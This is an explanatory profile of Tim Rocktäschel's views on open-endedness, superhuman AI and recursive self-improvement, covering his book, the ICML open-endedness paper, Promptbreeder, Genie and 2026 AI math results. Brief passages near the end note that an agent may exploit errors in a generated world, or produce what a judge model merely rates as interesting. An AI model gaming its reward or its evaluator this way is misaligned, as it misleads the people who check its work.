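# Tim Rocktäschel's public views on open-endedness, AGI and AI risk

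## Who Tim Rocktäschel is and what he expects of superhuman AI

Tim Rocktäschel is a professor of artificial intelligence at University College London (UCL) and a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive), a company that is trying to build AI that improves itself. He previously led the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable, and Rocktäschel believes AI cannot surpass people across the board without this property. He expects superhuman AI to do a large share of the world's scientific research, starting with research on AI.

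He has set out these views in a short popular book, in papers with many co-authors, in talks and interviews, and since 2026 through Recursive, a company with eight founders. An investor's praise of Recursive or a co-founder's forecast is evidence about the company and its circle, but he might put the matter differently himself, as he does on timing.

### Career

Rocktäschel studied computer science in Berlin and did his doctorate at UCL from 2013 to 2017. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, his doctoral work was about combining formal logic with representation learning, in which a neural network learns which features of the data matter. In 2016 he gave a talk in Cambridge called "Strong Structural Priors for Neural Network Architectures". A structural prior is an assumption about a problem that people build into the network meant to solve it.

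Ten years later he describes the history of his field as the gradual abandonment of such assumptions. In a television interview of June 2026, carried on Dailymotion, he recalled that linguists once specified by hand the features a language system should use, until deep learning made that work unnecessary. Researchers then designed separate network architectures for separate problems, until the transformer, the general-purpose design behind today's language models, replaced them. Each time people stopped building their own strong biases into the models, he said, the models got better. He called it the "logical conclusion" to automate research itself, from having an idea to implementing it and checking whether it works.

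This is a generalization from very few cases, and the last step differs from the earlier ones. When deep learning replaced hand-made features, researchers still chose the measure of success, usually the error on a fixed prediction task, and the algorithm only had to reduce that error. A system that does research has to judge which problems are worth working on and which results are good.

Rocktäschel has worked towards that harder case for some time. In 2018, after a year of postdoctoral work at Oxford, he joined the London laboratory of what is now Meta AI, where he came to lead the team on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). He moved to DeepMind in May 2022 and became a full professor at UCL in October 2023. In spring 2024, in the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, Rocktäschel (2024) described his aim as AI that can "endlessly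 improve and expand its capabilities". The talk was to cover agents that set themselves problems and goals, and world models, which generate an environment and predict how it changes when an agent acts in it.

He is principal investigator of the DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge) Lab at UCL, according to London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel*. DARK is now one of five groups in the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), a publicly funded programme across Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches* names Jakob Foerster of Oxford as BOLD's director and Rocktäschel as a member of its leadership team. When BOLD was new, University of Oxford (2026) quoted Rocktäschel as excited that it would let academics "reinvent the AI stack of the future". BOLD's goals differ somewhat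 from those of Recursive, a private company that aims to automate the scientific method in full. Jim Naismith, who heads the Oxford division involved, describes BOLD's focus as putting "the human in the loop", and the programme is committed to open science.

The founders incorporated Recursive in London around December 2025, according to Pratty's *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (2026). They launched it publicly in May 2026, with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV and Greycroft led the round, and Nvidia and AMD Ventures took part, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. GV is Alphabet's venture capital arm (The Next Web, 2026), so the parent company of Rocktäschel's former employer now has a stake in his new one. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, is chief executive. The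 other founders are Jeff Clune, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

### What counts as superhuman

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI that exceeds all people across a wide range of tasks. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid that makes the difference between the two easier to see. The paper is on the reading list for *Is Artificial Superintelligence Imminent?*, a 2024 episode of the TWIML podcast in which Rocktäschel discussed whether superintelligence is attainable and how it might be reached.

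Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on generality and performance. A narrow system handles one task or a cluster of related tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "no AI". An emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert one the 90th and a virtuoso one the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone.

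AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is at the top level of the narrow column because no person can beat it at those games and it can do nothing else. ASI is the same level of performance in the general column. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed no system there and rated the ChatGPT of the day "emerging", four levels lower. On this grid, AI reached superhuman performance long ago but lacks the breadth to count as ASI. A system that beat 99% of specialists in every field would still fall short of ASI.

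There may be several ways up. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, distinguishes four routes from AGI to ASI:

- larger models and more data;
- new technical paradigms;
- better coordination among many agents;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving, so that gains can build on one another.

Recursive has committed to the last of these, calling it the "fastest path to superintelligence" in its launch announcement, as quoted by The Decoder. Genewein treats it as one of many paths.

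### The 2024 book

Rocktäschel's fullest statement of his views for general readers is *Artificial Intelligence: 10 Things You Should Know*, a 128-page book of ten essays that Seven Dials published in September 2024. Hachette UK's page for the book carries endorsements from two scientists, both from his own circle: Clune, later his co-founder, and Edward Hughes, then a colleague at DeepMind.

Part of the book is about why a program that only guesses the next word should turn out to be intelligent. Readers on the Goodreads page for *Artificial Intelligence* single out his treatment of next-word prediction and the slogan that compression is intelligence. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that comes next, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit if *p* is 1/2 and about ten bits if *p* is 1/1,000.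 The model that best predicts a whole library therefore also compresses it the most. To keep shortening the file, a model has to learn the text's regularities, from spelling and grammar to facts about the world and the steps of an argument. More data helps partly because it contains regularities that don't show up in a smaller sample. This doesn't prove the slogan, since a sceptic can accept the mathematics and still deny that a very good compressor understands anything.

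Human writing is also finite, and it contains what people already know. Alfred Holmes, a Goodreads reader, says the book looks past the limits of data to some kind of reinforcement learning. Another reader mentions a link between intelligence and games, and a third came away thinking of open-endedness as essential to superintelligence. Together, these themes form a case that superhuman AI is attainable. Predicting human text takes a model a long way towards human knowledge, and a system that produces its own experience, as AlphaZero did, can continue from there. Rocktäschel said something similar in the 2026 interview, where he described a model in reinforcement learning as generating its own data while it acts. The case is weakest when extended from games to other fields, because most sciences have no equivalent of the chess rules that determine who has won.

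The book also discusses consciousness through the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. Philosophers usually apply the puzzle to minds by imagining a surgeon who replaces a brain's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same work. No single replacement seems able to end consciousness, so perhaps the material does not matter. The reader who mentions this passage found it persuasive. The standard reply is that removing sand from a heap one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap, even though no single grain makes the difference.

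Rocktäschel was more cautious about robots. According to a reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, he argues that data on "how to physically act in the real world" are hard to get because people cannot explain in detail how they do things that come easily to them, such as riding a bicycle. The internet has plenty of text but very little data on the forces in a cyclist's hands. This explanation of why people still do chores such as folding laundry themselves has held up fairly well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, which was still a prediction in November 2026.

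Rocktäschel discusses danger mostly at the end of the book. In the tenth chapter, he asks how people can supervise AI that is in some respects smarter than they are. The NetGalley reviewer found his answer inconclusive, and one reader enjoyed the chapter's moral dilemmas. Holmes thought the book said too little about safety, while Paul Duplys lists safety among the challenges it examines. Both are probably right, and Rocktäschel raises the problem without working it through. Another reader complained that he gives only his own view of progress and risk, when a survey of different views would have served a beginner better.

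His firmest advice in that chapter is that people should watch the rate of progress and not let the "silly mistakes" of current systems blindside them. This was sound advice about capabilities, but a reader who takes it seriously should also apply it to the supervision problem, because fast progress leaves less time to solve it.

### How soon

In his book, Rocktäschel expects AI to become more intelligent than any human scientist at any point in their career, according to a Goodreads review by Rebecca Bradley, who had hoped for a more neutral guide and found a "cheerleader". Rocktäschel gives no date for this. He was writing in 2024, about systems that are now long out of date.

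In June 2026, an interviewer on Dailymotion asked Rocktäschel what time frame Recursive was working to, and he answered "Two years", which means the middle of 2028. Miller reported the same target on 11 June in *Recursive Superintelligence Aims to Revolutionize AI Development* (2026). Asked whether he really thought self-improving AI would exist by then, Rocktäschel turned to what the term means. He said that in a sense it has always existed, because a model in reinforcement learning already learns from its own experience. The real shift, he said, would come when AI forms ideas and explanations in language and builds on its earlier discoveries.

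Whether this forecast has come true by 2028 will depend on how it is interpreted. A system could build on its own discoveries while people still chose its goals and checked its work. That would be much less than the loop described in Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026), in which a model programs a more powerful copy of itself, the copy does the same, and so on. Seven weeks after the television interview, Clune told Schlak that the chance of self-improving AI was about 10% within two years and 50% within five. The two founders may mean different things, or the company may be working towards a two-year target that Clune expects it to miss.

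Forecasts outside the company also vary widely. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, as Patel reports. Rocktäschel's two-year timeline no longer looks eccentric, since Kokotajlo expects a stronger event than the one Rocktäschel described on a similar schedule.

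The evidence from late 2026 doesn't make it look eccentric either, though it falls short of a closed loop. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. In November METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports both with some suspicion, noting that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful and was about to sell shares to the public. Even at face value, the estimate describes people and AI speeding up research together. When Schlak wrote in July, AI could improve small parts of its own software, such as the code that controls how fast a model trains, but no AI could make a complete, better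 copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the real gap was verification. A system that cannot tell whether what it has made is any good may stop improving after one round.

### The information barrier

Rocktäschel's case for wanting such systems is based on an idea from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of essays on the far future of technology, Lem worried that scientific knowledge grows exponentially and that the supply of people able to work on it cannot keep pace. A civilisation eventually reaches an information barrier, where there is more knowledge than people can follow or fit together. Lem proposed to "farm" information by letting theories grow through an automatic process modelled on biological evolution. Rocktäschel discussed the barrier at Recursive's launch, and the company proposes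 to overcome it by automating the scientific method, beginning with AI research, as The Decoder reports.

Rocktäschel describes the benefit in general terms. In the June interview, he said humanity got as far as it has by attaining knowledge that then solves a lot of problems, and AI that makes discoveries and builds on them would add to that knowledge. GV, an investor in the company, made the specific promises of medicines, battery chemistries and fusion power, and also spoke of a first system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs".

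However, Lem's barrier is a problem of absorbing knowledge, and a machine that produces more knowledge could make it worse. AI could do the absorbing too, so that people receive the medicine without following the science behind it. Or AI could explain its findings, but then the speed at which people learn would be the limit again. Rocktäschel's idea of open-endedness is closer to the second option, because a discovery counts only if an observer can learn from it. He has not said how a system that produces knowledge faster than anyone can read it would meet that condition.

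His remarks about robots point to a more practical limit. Experiments on AI run on computers, so a system can propose one, run it and read the result. A new drug or battery has to be tested in a laboratory, where data are slow and expensive to collect. Starting with AI research makes sense for that reason, but success there would be weak evidence of how quickly chemistry will follow.

Rocktäschel himself worries more about electricity. He told the interviewer that if Recursive succeeds, solving a scientific problem will become mostly a question of how much energy and computing power one is willing to use. Speaking about Britain, he said that countries with high energy prices would find it hard to take advantage of such a machine. In July 2026 Amazon announced a multi-year agreement to sell Recursive $410 million worth of computing.

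## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

The fullest defence of Rocktäschel's claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended is *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024), a position paper that eight Google DeepMind researchers presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis are joint first authors and Rocktäschel is listed last, so the wording is only partly his. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues define open-endedness, then claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) must have it and that the fastest way to ASI is to combine open-ended algorithms with foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that include today's language models. The first claim is close to a matter of definition, while the second is a prediction about engineering and needs a different kind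 of evidence.

### Stepping stones

The term "open-endedness" comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computer programs. Researchers in that field wanted to reproduce the way biological evolution keeps producing new forms. Their evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, change them at random and breed from the best. These algorithms became good at particular problems, but according to an essay published by O'Reilly, they "don't keep inventing new things you never imagined".

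In the abstract of his ICLR keynote, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, Rocktäschel credits Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune with pioneering open-endedness in AI. Lehman's dissertation introduced novelty search, according to an Imbue interview with him. This algorithm keeps a candidate because it differs from earlier ones, whether or not it scores well on the goal.

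Ignoring a goal can help in reaching it. For example, suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it is to the exit in a straight line. If a dead end runs up to the exit wall, the robot will go there and stay, because every way out lowers its score. The real route may first lead away from the exit. A robot that scores for reaching new places soon runs out of them in the dead end and tries the other corridors.

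Stanley and Lehman think invention is often like this maze, because the stepping stones to a distant goal may look nothing like the goal. Roberta Raileanu, who now leads DeepMind's open-endedness team, gave an example in a talk that an investor wrote up as Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). The personal computer depended on the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals. Nobody in the 1800s could have reached the computer by building bigger abacuses, and a programme that funded only better calculating devices would have passed over the vacuum tube.

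Examples like the vacuum tube benefit from hindsight. Plenty of curiosities led nowhere, and someone deciding which to keep cannot know in advance which will prove useful. Raileanu also grants that machine learning has made much of its progress by improving on benchmarks, so fixed objectives clearly work when the measure of progress is a good guide to the next step. The argument is strongest for distant goals that have no such guide.

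Novelty alone is also a poor guide, because random noise is always new. Stanley and Lehman therefore wanted the search to favour what is interesting as well as new. Hughes and colleagues try to define "interesting" precisely.

### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything it outputs, such as game moves, programs or scientific papers. After seeing the artifacts up to time *t*, an observer predicts the artifact at a later time *T*, and the loss ℓ(*t*,*T*) measures how wrong the prediction is. E[ℓ(*t*,*T*)] is the expected loss, averaged over any randomness in the artifacts.

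The system shows **novelty** if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ such that

E[ℓ(*t*,*T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*,*T*)].

However far ahead an observer looks with what they know now, something harder to predict lies further on. The system shows **learnability** if, for every artifact *T* and any two earlier times *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′,*T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*,*T*)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable. It is learnable if seeing more of its history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

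Suppose an observer who has seen 10 artifacts has an expected loss of 2 on artifact 20 and 5 on artifact 40. The later artifact is harder to predict from the same knowledge, which illustrates novelty. Learnability is illustrated if the expected loss on artifact 20 falls from 2 to 1 once the observer has seen 15 artifacts. The system is open-ended only if both conditions hold throughout the sequence, so one comparison of each kind isn't enough. For example, novelty also requires an artifact beyond 40 with an expected loss above 5 for the observer who has seen only 10.

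A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. An observer can learn the overall statistics of the static, so their expected loss may fall for a while, say from 5 after 10 frames to 4.9 after 15. But every frame comes from the same distribution, so if the observer's expected loss on frame 20 is 4.9, it is also 4.9 on frame 40. Hughes and colleagues say novelty disappears once the observer has learned the distribution, but if the observer applies one model to all future frames, there was no novelty to begin with. They also imagine someone switching the television at intervals to an arbitrary new channel. Each switch may be a surprise, but the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one, so learnability fails.

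The definition accounts for interestingness only implicitly, through the observer's choice of loss, which determines which features of an artifact count. In one of the paper's examples, a research student follows another laboratory's publications, ignoring the font and attending to the methods. The student finds the laboratory open-ended if its later papers are more surprising but the earlier ones help the student understand them. The observer must choose the loss before seeing the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the papers, invent their own line of research and credit the laboratory with it.

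An appendix restates these definitions in terms of compression, a theme of Rocktäschel's book. In this version, novelty means later artifacts take more bits to store, and learnability means an observer who has seen more can store the same artifact in fewer bits. The authors conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

The formula for learnability is too strict, because a single artifact that teaches the observer nothing violates it. The authors suggest a weaker version in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise. The formula for novelty is too lax, because it sets no minimum size for the increase in expected loss. Expected losses of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, satisfy it forever, although most people would say such a system had stopped producing anything new.

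### Four cases

The paper's best example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players. The artifacts are the successive strategies it learned in training. They were novel to experts because they included winning moves that a professional would hardly ever play, and learnable because people improved by studying them. But AlphaGo only plays Go. The paper adds that people could follow its discoveries largely because people invented the game, and that the rules kept the search manageable. An open-ended system can also leave gaps in its field. Other researchers later beat programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, using methods simple enough for amateurs to learn.

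AdA, an agent that Rocktäschel and others at DeepMind built, is somewhat broader. It learns in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its training favours the tasks it can learn most from. An observer keeps seeing it acquire new skills in an order that makes some sense, but the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended over that time horizon. They expect that ten times as much computing would exhaust the novelty, and that sustaining it would require a richer world and a more capable agent.

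POET pairs each agent in a population with its own terrain and changes the terrains gradually. Large changes build up from small ones, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its present form, which makes the sequence learnable. POET sometimes moves an agent to another terrain. Some agents end up crossing terrain that no agent learned to cross by training on it directly, which is the paper's best evidence for stepping stones. POET is limited to terrains its designers' code can describe, so nothing new is left once its agents can cross all of them.

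The paper argues that foundation models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended. If a model has learned from the data, the data must be learnable, and an observer who has learned it too will find the model's output no more surprising than TV static. This argument depends on a change of observer. AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human experts, while foundation models fail for an observer who can model their entire training data, which no human can do. An equally capable observer would not find AlphaGo open-ended either, and the paper's appendix makes this point about an oracle that already knows perfect play.

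Hughes and colleagues accept that a foundation model may seem open-ended to people when the subject is broad, much as someone reading through Wikipedia keeps finding new things until they start forgetting the old ones. But they say narrower tasks such as planning expose the models' limits. That was a fair description of the models of 2023, but it doesn't follow from the definition. They also concede that developers retrain models on new data and that a model's output depends on its context. They think both could help make foundation models open-ended.

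### From superhuman to open-ended

The main argument starts from the definition of ASI as a system that surpasses everyone at a wide range of tasks. People build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A system that couldn't do this would be worse than people at one of the most important things they do, so it would not be superhuman.

The conclusion follows almost immediately if discovery is one of the tasks, but a wide range of tasks need not include discovery, and without it the argument fails. A system could conceivably give better answers than any expert in medicine, law and engineering but never come up with a question of its own. Whether to call it superintelligent is mostly a matter of definition. Requiring discovery is still somewhat useful, because it gives researchers a reason to test for discovery as well as good answers.

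Even if superhuman ability includes making discoveries, the argument doesn't establish that superhuman AI must be open-ended in the formal sense. The formal definition has no time limit, and no person or society has shown that it can keep inventing forever. To surpass people, a system only has to keep going further than they do, which requires open-endedness over a long but finite period.

Learnability is a bigger problem. A machine that made discovery after discovery that no human could follow would be superhuman at science by any ordinary standard, but it would not be open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues give a small example from Go, where an average player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero because its style has become too strange. They answer that superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it, and that a system nobody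 can follow is neither useful nor safe. That is a good reason to want ASI to be learnable, but it doesn't show that ASI must be. The word "essential" in the paper's title therefore covers both a claim that is nearly true by definition, that ASI produces discoveries, and a recommendation that people remain able to understand them.

Whether ASI must be open-ended is a separate question from how to build it. ASI might have to be capable of discovery and still come out of a training process that nobody would call open-ended. An aircraft has to fly, but it doesn't follow that engineers should breed aircraft as evolution bred birds. Rocktäschel doesn't separate the two questions in his keynote abstract, where he writes that the pursuit of ASI "requires a shift from narrow objective optimization" towards open-endedness.

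Hughes and colleagues make a more careful claim in the paper. They accept that a system could in principle learn discovery from a fixed dataset, since any future ASI will have learned from some total body of data, but they think nobody is likely to be able to collect that data efficiently in advance. To keep surprising and teaching an observer, a system has to adjust to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. A static dataset could teach this skill only if it recorded how ideas developed, and people seldom write down their false starts. Hughes and colleagues would instead have the system gather its own data as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results.

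This is a plausible empirical claim about efficiency, but it leaves many options between passive training on a fixed corpus and a fully open-ended algorithm. For example, a model that practises on a large fixed set of problems with checkable answers produces its own experience but does not choose its own direction. The paper does not estimate how capable such intermediate methods could make a model.

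### Novel to whom?

The paper uses the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse may find each design new but cannot learn from any of them. An alien with far greater knowledge understands every design and is surprised by none. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both new and instructive, so the system is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

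Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer, and critics have concluded that there is nothing objective to measure. Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed. If the observers are people, an experimenter can measure how well people predict the system's output. That seems right, and many legitimate properties, such as a book's readability, are relative in the same way.

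They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction. This idealised method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. But an observer that predicts this well resembles the alien. Once it had worked out the program behind a deterministic system, little would surprise it. Reasonable observers might then agree mainly that very little is open-ended, which would not help in deciding whether a system is useful to people.

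A segment of Rocktäschel's 2024 podcast interview, *Open-Ended AI*, covers the subjective nature of interestingness and learnability. The interview's references include Stephen Wolfram's work on observers with limited computing power. Such limits matter more to the argument than the Solomonoff ideal does, because people's own limits make AlphaGo open-ended to them.

In practice, someone or something has to observe the artifacts at scale. Hughes and colleagues propose human ratings, a statistical model that learns as the artifacts arrive, or a language model acting as judge. Language models are trained on so much human writing that they may have learned what people find interesting. Raileanu also uses a language model in this role, but calls it a stopgap because nobody yet knows how to reward novelty or taste directly. A system guided by such a judge might end up producing what the judge rates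 as interesting, so people would have to check now and then that they still agree with its ratings.

### The mathematics of 2026

Since the paper appeared, AI has produced many discoveries in mathematics, a field in which proofs can settle what is correct. In July 2026 a model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which held that if a map uses polynomials to send each point of a space to another point, and is reversible near every point, then it is reversible as a whole. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable did work that led to a counterexample in three dimensions.

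The mathematician Terence Tao examined the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog *What's new*. A short calculation shows that the map is locally reversible everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. Finding the map by brute force looks hopeless, because 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, far more than the map has coefficients to adjust.

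At first the formula looked like a miracle, and Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. People then found one. In Tao's version, the map essentially multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three starting points lead to the same cubic. Near any one starting point, though, it's clear which factor was which. One step, which turns the set of starting points into ordinary three-dimensional space, still has no geometric explanation that satisfies Tao.

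The counterexample was new to mathematicians, and they could learn from it after some work of their own. But it is a single artifact, and the definition applies to sequences. To be learnable in the formal sense, studying this counterexample would have to make the next result easier to predict. The two-dimensional case remains open and might provide a test of this.

OpenAI's October 2026 release is more like a sequence. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 open problems and made progress on 372 of them. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of those, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. They judge at least three of the results to be of Fields Medal standard. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs. Almost all came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More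 Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

The 2024 claim by Hughes and colleagues that foundation models are limited in their capability to discover new knowledge no longer holds, at least in mathematics. Their doubts about passive training still stand, because today's leading models also use reinforcement learning, which is one of the paper's suggestions. The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that discovery requires giving up narrow objectives, because "Prove or disprove this statement" is about as narrow as an objective can be, and it was enough for work of the highest standard.

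However, people chose nearly all of the problems. Hughes, in a talk written up in Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), wanted AI to define problems as well as solve them, and Raileanu thinks most breakthroughs are a matter of finding the right problem. The formal definition covers only the artifacts a system produces, not who chooses the problems, so a system that answers ever harder questions from people could qualify. But the paper also says that the observer must not intervene in the system. If mathematicians both supply the problems and judge the answers, the open-ended system may be the mathematicians and the model together.

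There is little sign that the results build on one another either. In June 2026 Rocktäschel described the real shift as AI building on its own earlier discoveries. The hundreds of results mostly come from separate prompts, which makes them closer to a large batch than to a line of research in which each paper depends on earlier ones.

Learnability is uneven too. In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The disproof rested on an elegant idea, but people had to rewrite it to make it clear, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* In the October release, only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, as Leech and colleagues note. For the rest, readers get the finished argument without the false starts. The human record has the same gap, which makes discovery hard to learn, according to the paper.

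Willison (2026) recalls Tao describing a future of "big mathematics" in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. The Jacobian map already doesn't fit that division well, because finding it was hardly routine. A better test of the paper's claim would be to let one system choose its own problems for a year and then ask mathematicians to predict its later results. If those who had read its early papers predicted better than those who hadn't, but the results still kept surprising them, the system would be open-ended for that audience over that year.

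## How he proposes to build AI that improves itself

Rocktäschel outlined his route to self-improving AI in his keynote at ICLR 2025. According to the abstract, the connection between open-endedness and foundation models "points towards automating innovation itself". An open-ended search needs a supply of promising variations, but most random changes to a program or a sentence break it. A language model has learned from enough code and prose to suggest changes a person might try. The search then improves on the model's first answer by keeping what works and varying it again.

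The abstract lists three areas where he thinks this already works: writing prompts, finding inputs that make a model fail, and having models debate each other. It also describes world models that generate varied environments for training agents. He gave the talk before Recursive existed, and the company has since applied similar ideas to the code that trains a model.

### Promptbreeder

A prompt is the text a language model reads before it answers, and small changes in its wording can greatly affect the model's accuracy. An earlier program, Automatic Prompt Engineer, had a language model write and revise prompts, but the quality of the prompts levelled off after about three rounds. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) aimed to keep improving prompts beyond that point. Rocktäschel is the last of the paper's five authors, who all worked at Google DeepMind.

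Their program keeps a population of 50 units. For GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems, each unit contains two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt. The model uses one task-prompt to work on the problem and the other to get from the working to a final answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." One generation goes like this:

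1. The program sorts the units into random pairs.
2. It tests each unit on 100 random questions from the training set. The unit's fitness is the share it gets right.
3. In each pair, the fitter unit stays as it is and a copy of it replaces the loser.
4. The program mutates the copy, choosing at random from nine methods.

The basic method gives the language model the mutation-prompt *M* followed by a task-prompt *P*, and the model's reply becomes the new task-prompt:

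*P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*).

Another method rewrites the mutation-prompt first. The model receives a fixed instruction *H*, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", followed by *M*:

*M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*).

The program then uses *M*′ to rewrite the unit's task-prompt. It never scores *M*′ directly. A mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts it produces win their later contests, so the program improves both its task-prompts and the mutation-prompts that rewrite them.

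Some of the other methods keep the population varied. In one, the model sees a list of the current prompts, with near-duplicates removed, and adds to it. The program sorts the list from worst to best but labels it as best to worst. When the label was correct, the model's additions were too similar to the last entry.

Promptbreeder's runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations. On GSM8K, its best evolved prompts got 83.9% of the problems right without any worked examples. Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written strategy, scored 60.5% with the same underlying model, PaLM 2-L. OPRO scored 80.2%. It is the better baseline for judging whether self-reference helps, because it also searches for prompts automatically but never changes its mutation-prompt. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of self-reference, since OPRO tests its prompts on a small fixed set of problems while Promptbreeder draws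 on the whole training set.

Fernando and colleagues also removed the self-referential parts one at a time, and nearly every removal lowered the scores. The most useful part rewrites the problem description before evolution begins. These results are good evidence that a model can write better instructions for itself, but weaker evidence that the gains build on one another.

The winning GSM8K prompt was essentially the single word "SOLUTION". Nobody would have guessed it, but people learn little about mathematics or prompting from it, so it is novel without being very learnable. The program produced a more learnable result on hate speech, where it evolved two long, detailed prompts that classified 89% of examples correctly, compared with 80% for a simple handwritten one.

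The model's weights never change. Fernando and colleagues see this as an advantage, because rewriting text takes little compute and also works on models whose weights can't be accessed. But a better prompt mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. People also fixed the instruction *H*, the order in which the model applies the prompts, and the questions that determine fitness. Promptbreeder can improve the way it gets better at GSM8K, but it cannot replace GSM8K with a different task.

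### Worlds to practise in

An agent that learns by trial and error needs an environment to act in. AdA and POET, two systems Hughes and colleagues discuss, produced less and less novelty as they exhausted the environments their designers had built. *Genie*, a DeepMind project that Rocktäschel also worked on, was an attempt to learn environments from video instead. *Genie* (2024) calls the lack of rich and diverse environments one of the key limitations of reinforcement learning.

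The internet has a huge amount of video, but a recording of a game does not normally include the buttons the player pressed, so Genie has to infer them. During training, one part of the system compares successive frames and compresses the change between them into one of a small number of codes. Another part predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The earlier frames already determine much of the next one, so the code is most useful if it carries information they lack, such as whether the character jumped. The codes therefore come to work like buttons, although nobody has labelled them. After training, a person or an agent picks a code, the model generates the next frame, and the process repeats.

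The original Genie had a memory of only 16 frames, produced about one frame per second, and sometimes generated futures that made no sense. Genie 2, from late 2024, extended the method to larger, roughly three-dimensional worlds that start from a single image, according to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025). *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026), a paper about a later world model, lists 32 authors for Genie 2 in its references, including Jeff Clune and, in last place, Rocktäschel. Genie 3, from 2025, creates a world from a text description and runs it in real time at 24 frames per second, with minutes of coherent play. In October 2026, after Rocktäschel had left DeepMind, the company released Genie 4 as a limited preview.

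The generation of worlds has improved quickly, but he wants them for training agents, and there is less evidence that they work for that. The original paper covered this only briefly. A generated world does not come with a goal, so someone still has to define success in it. If the model gets the physics wrong, an agent may learn to exploit the mistake and then fail elsewhere. The 2024 argument about fixed datasets also applies to a world model, because it has learned from a fixed collection of videos. To keep an agent learning, another process has to choose which world to generate next, perhaps by favouring those the agent can learn most from, as AdA's training did.

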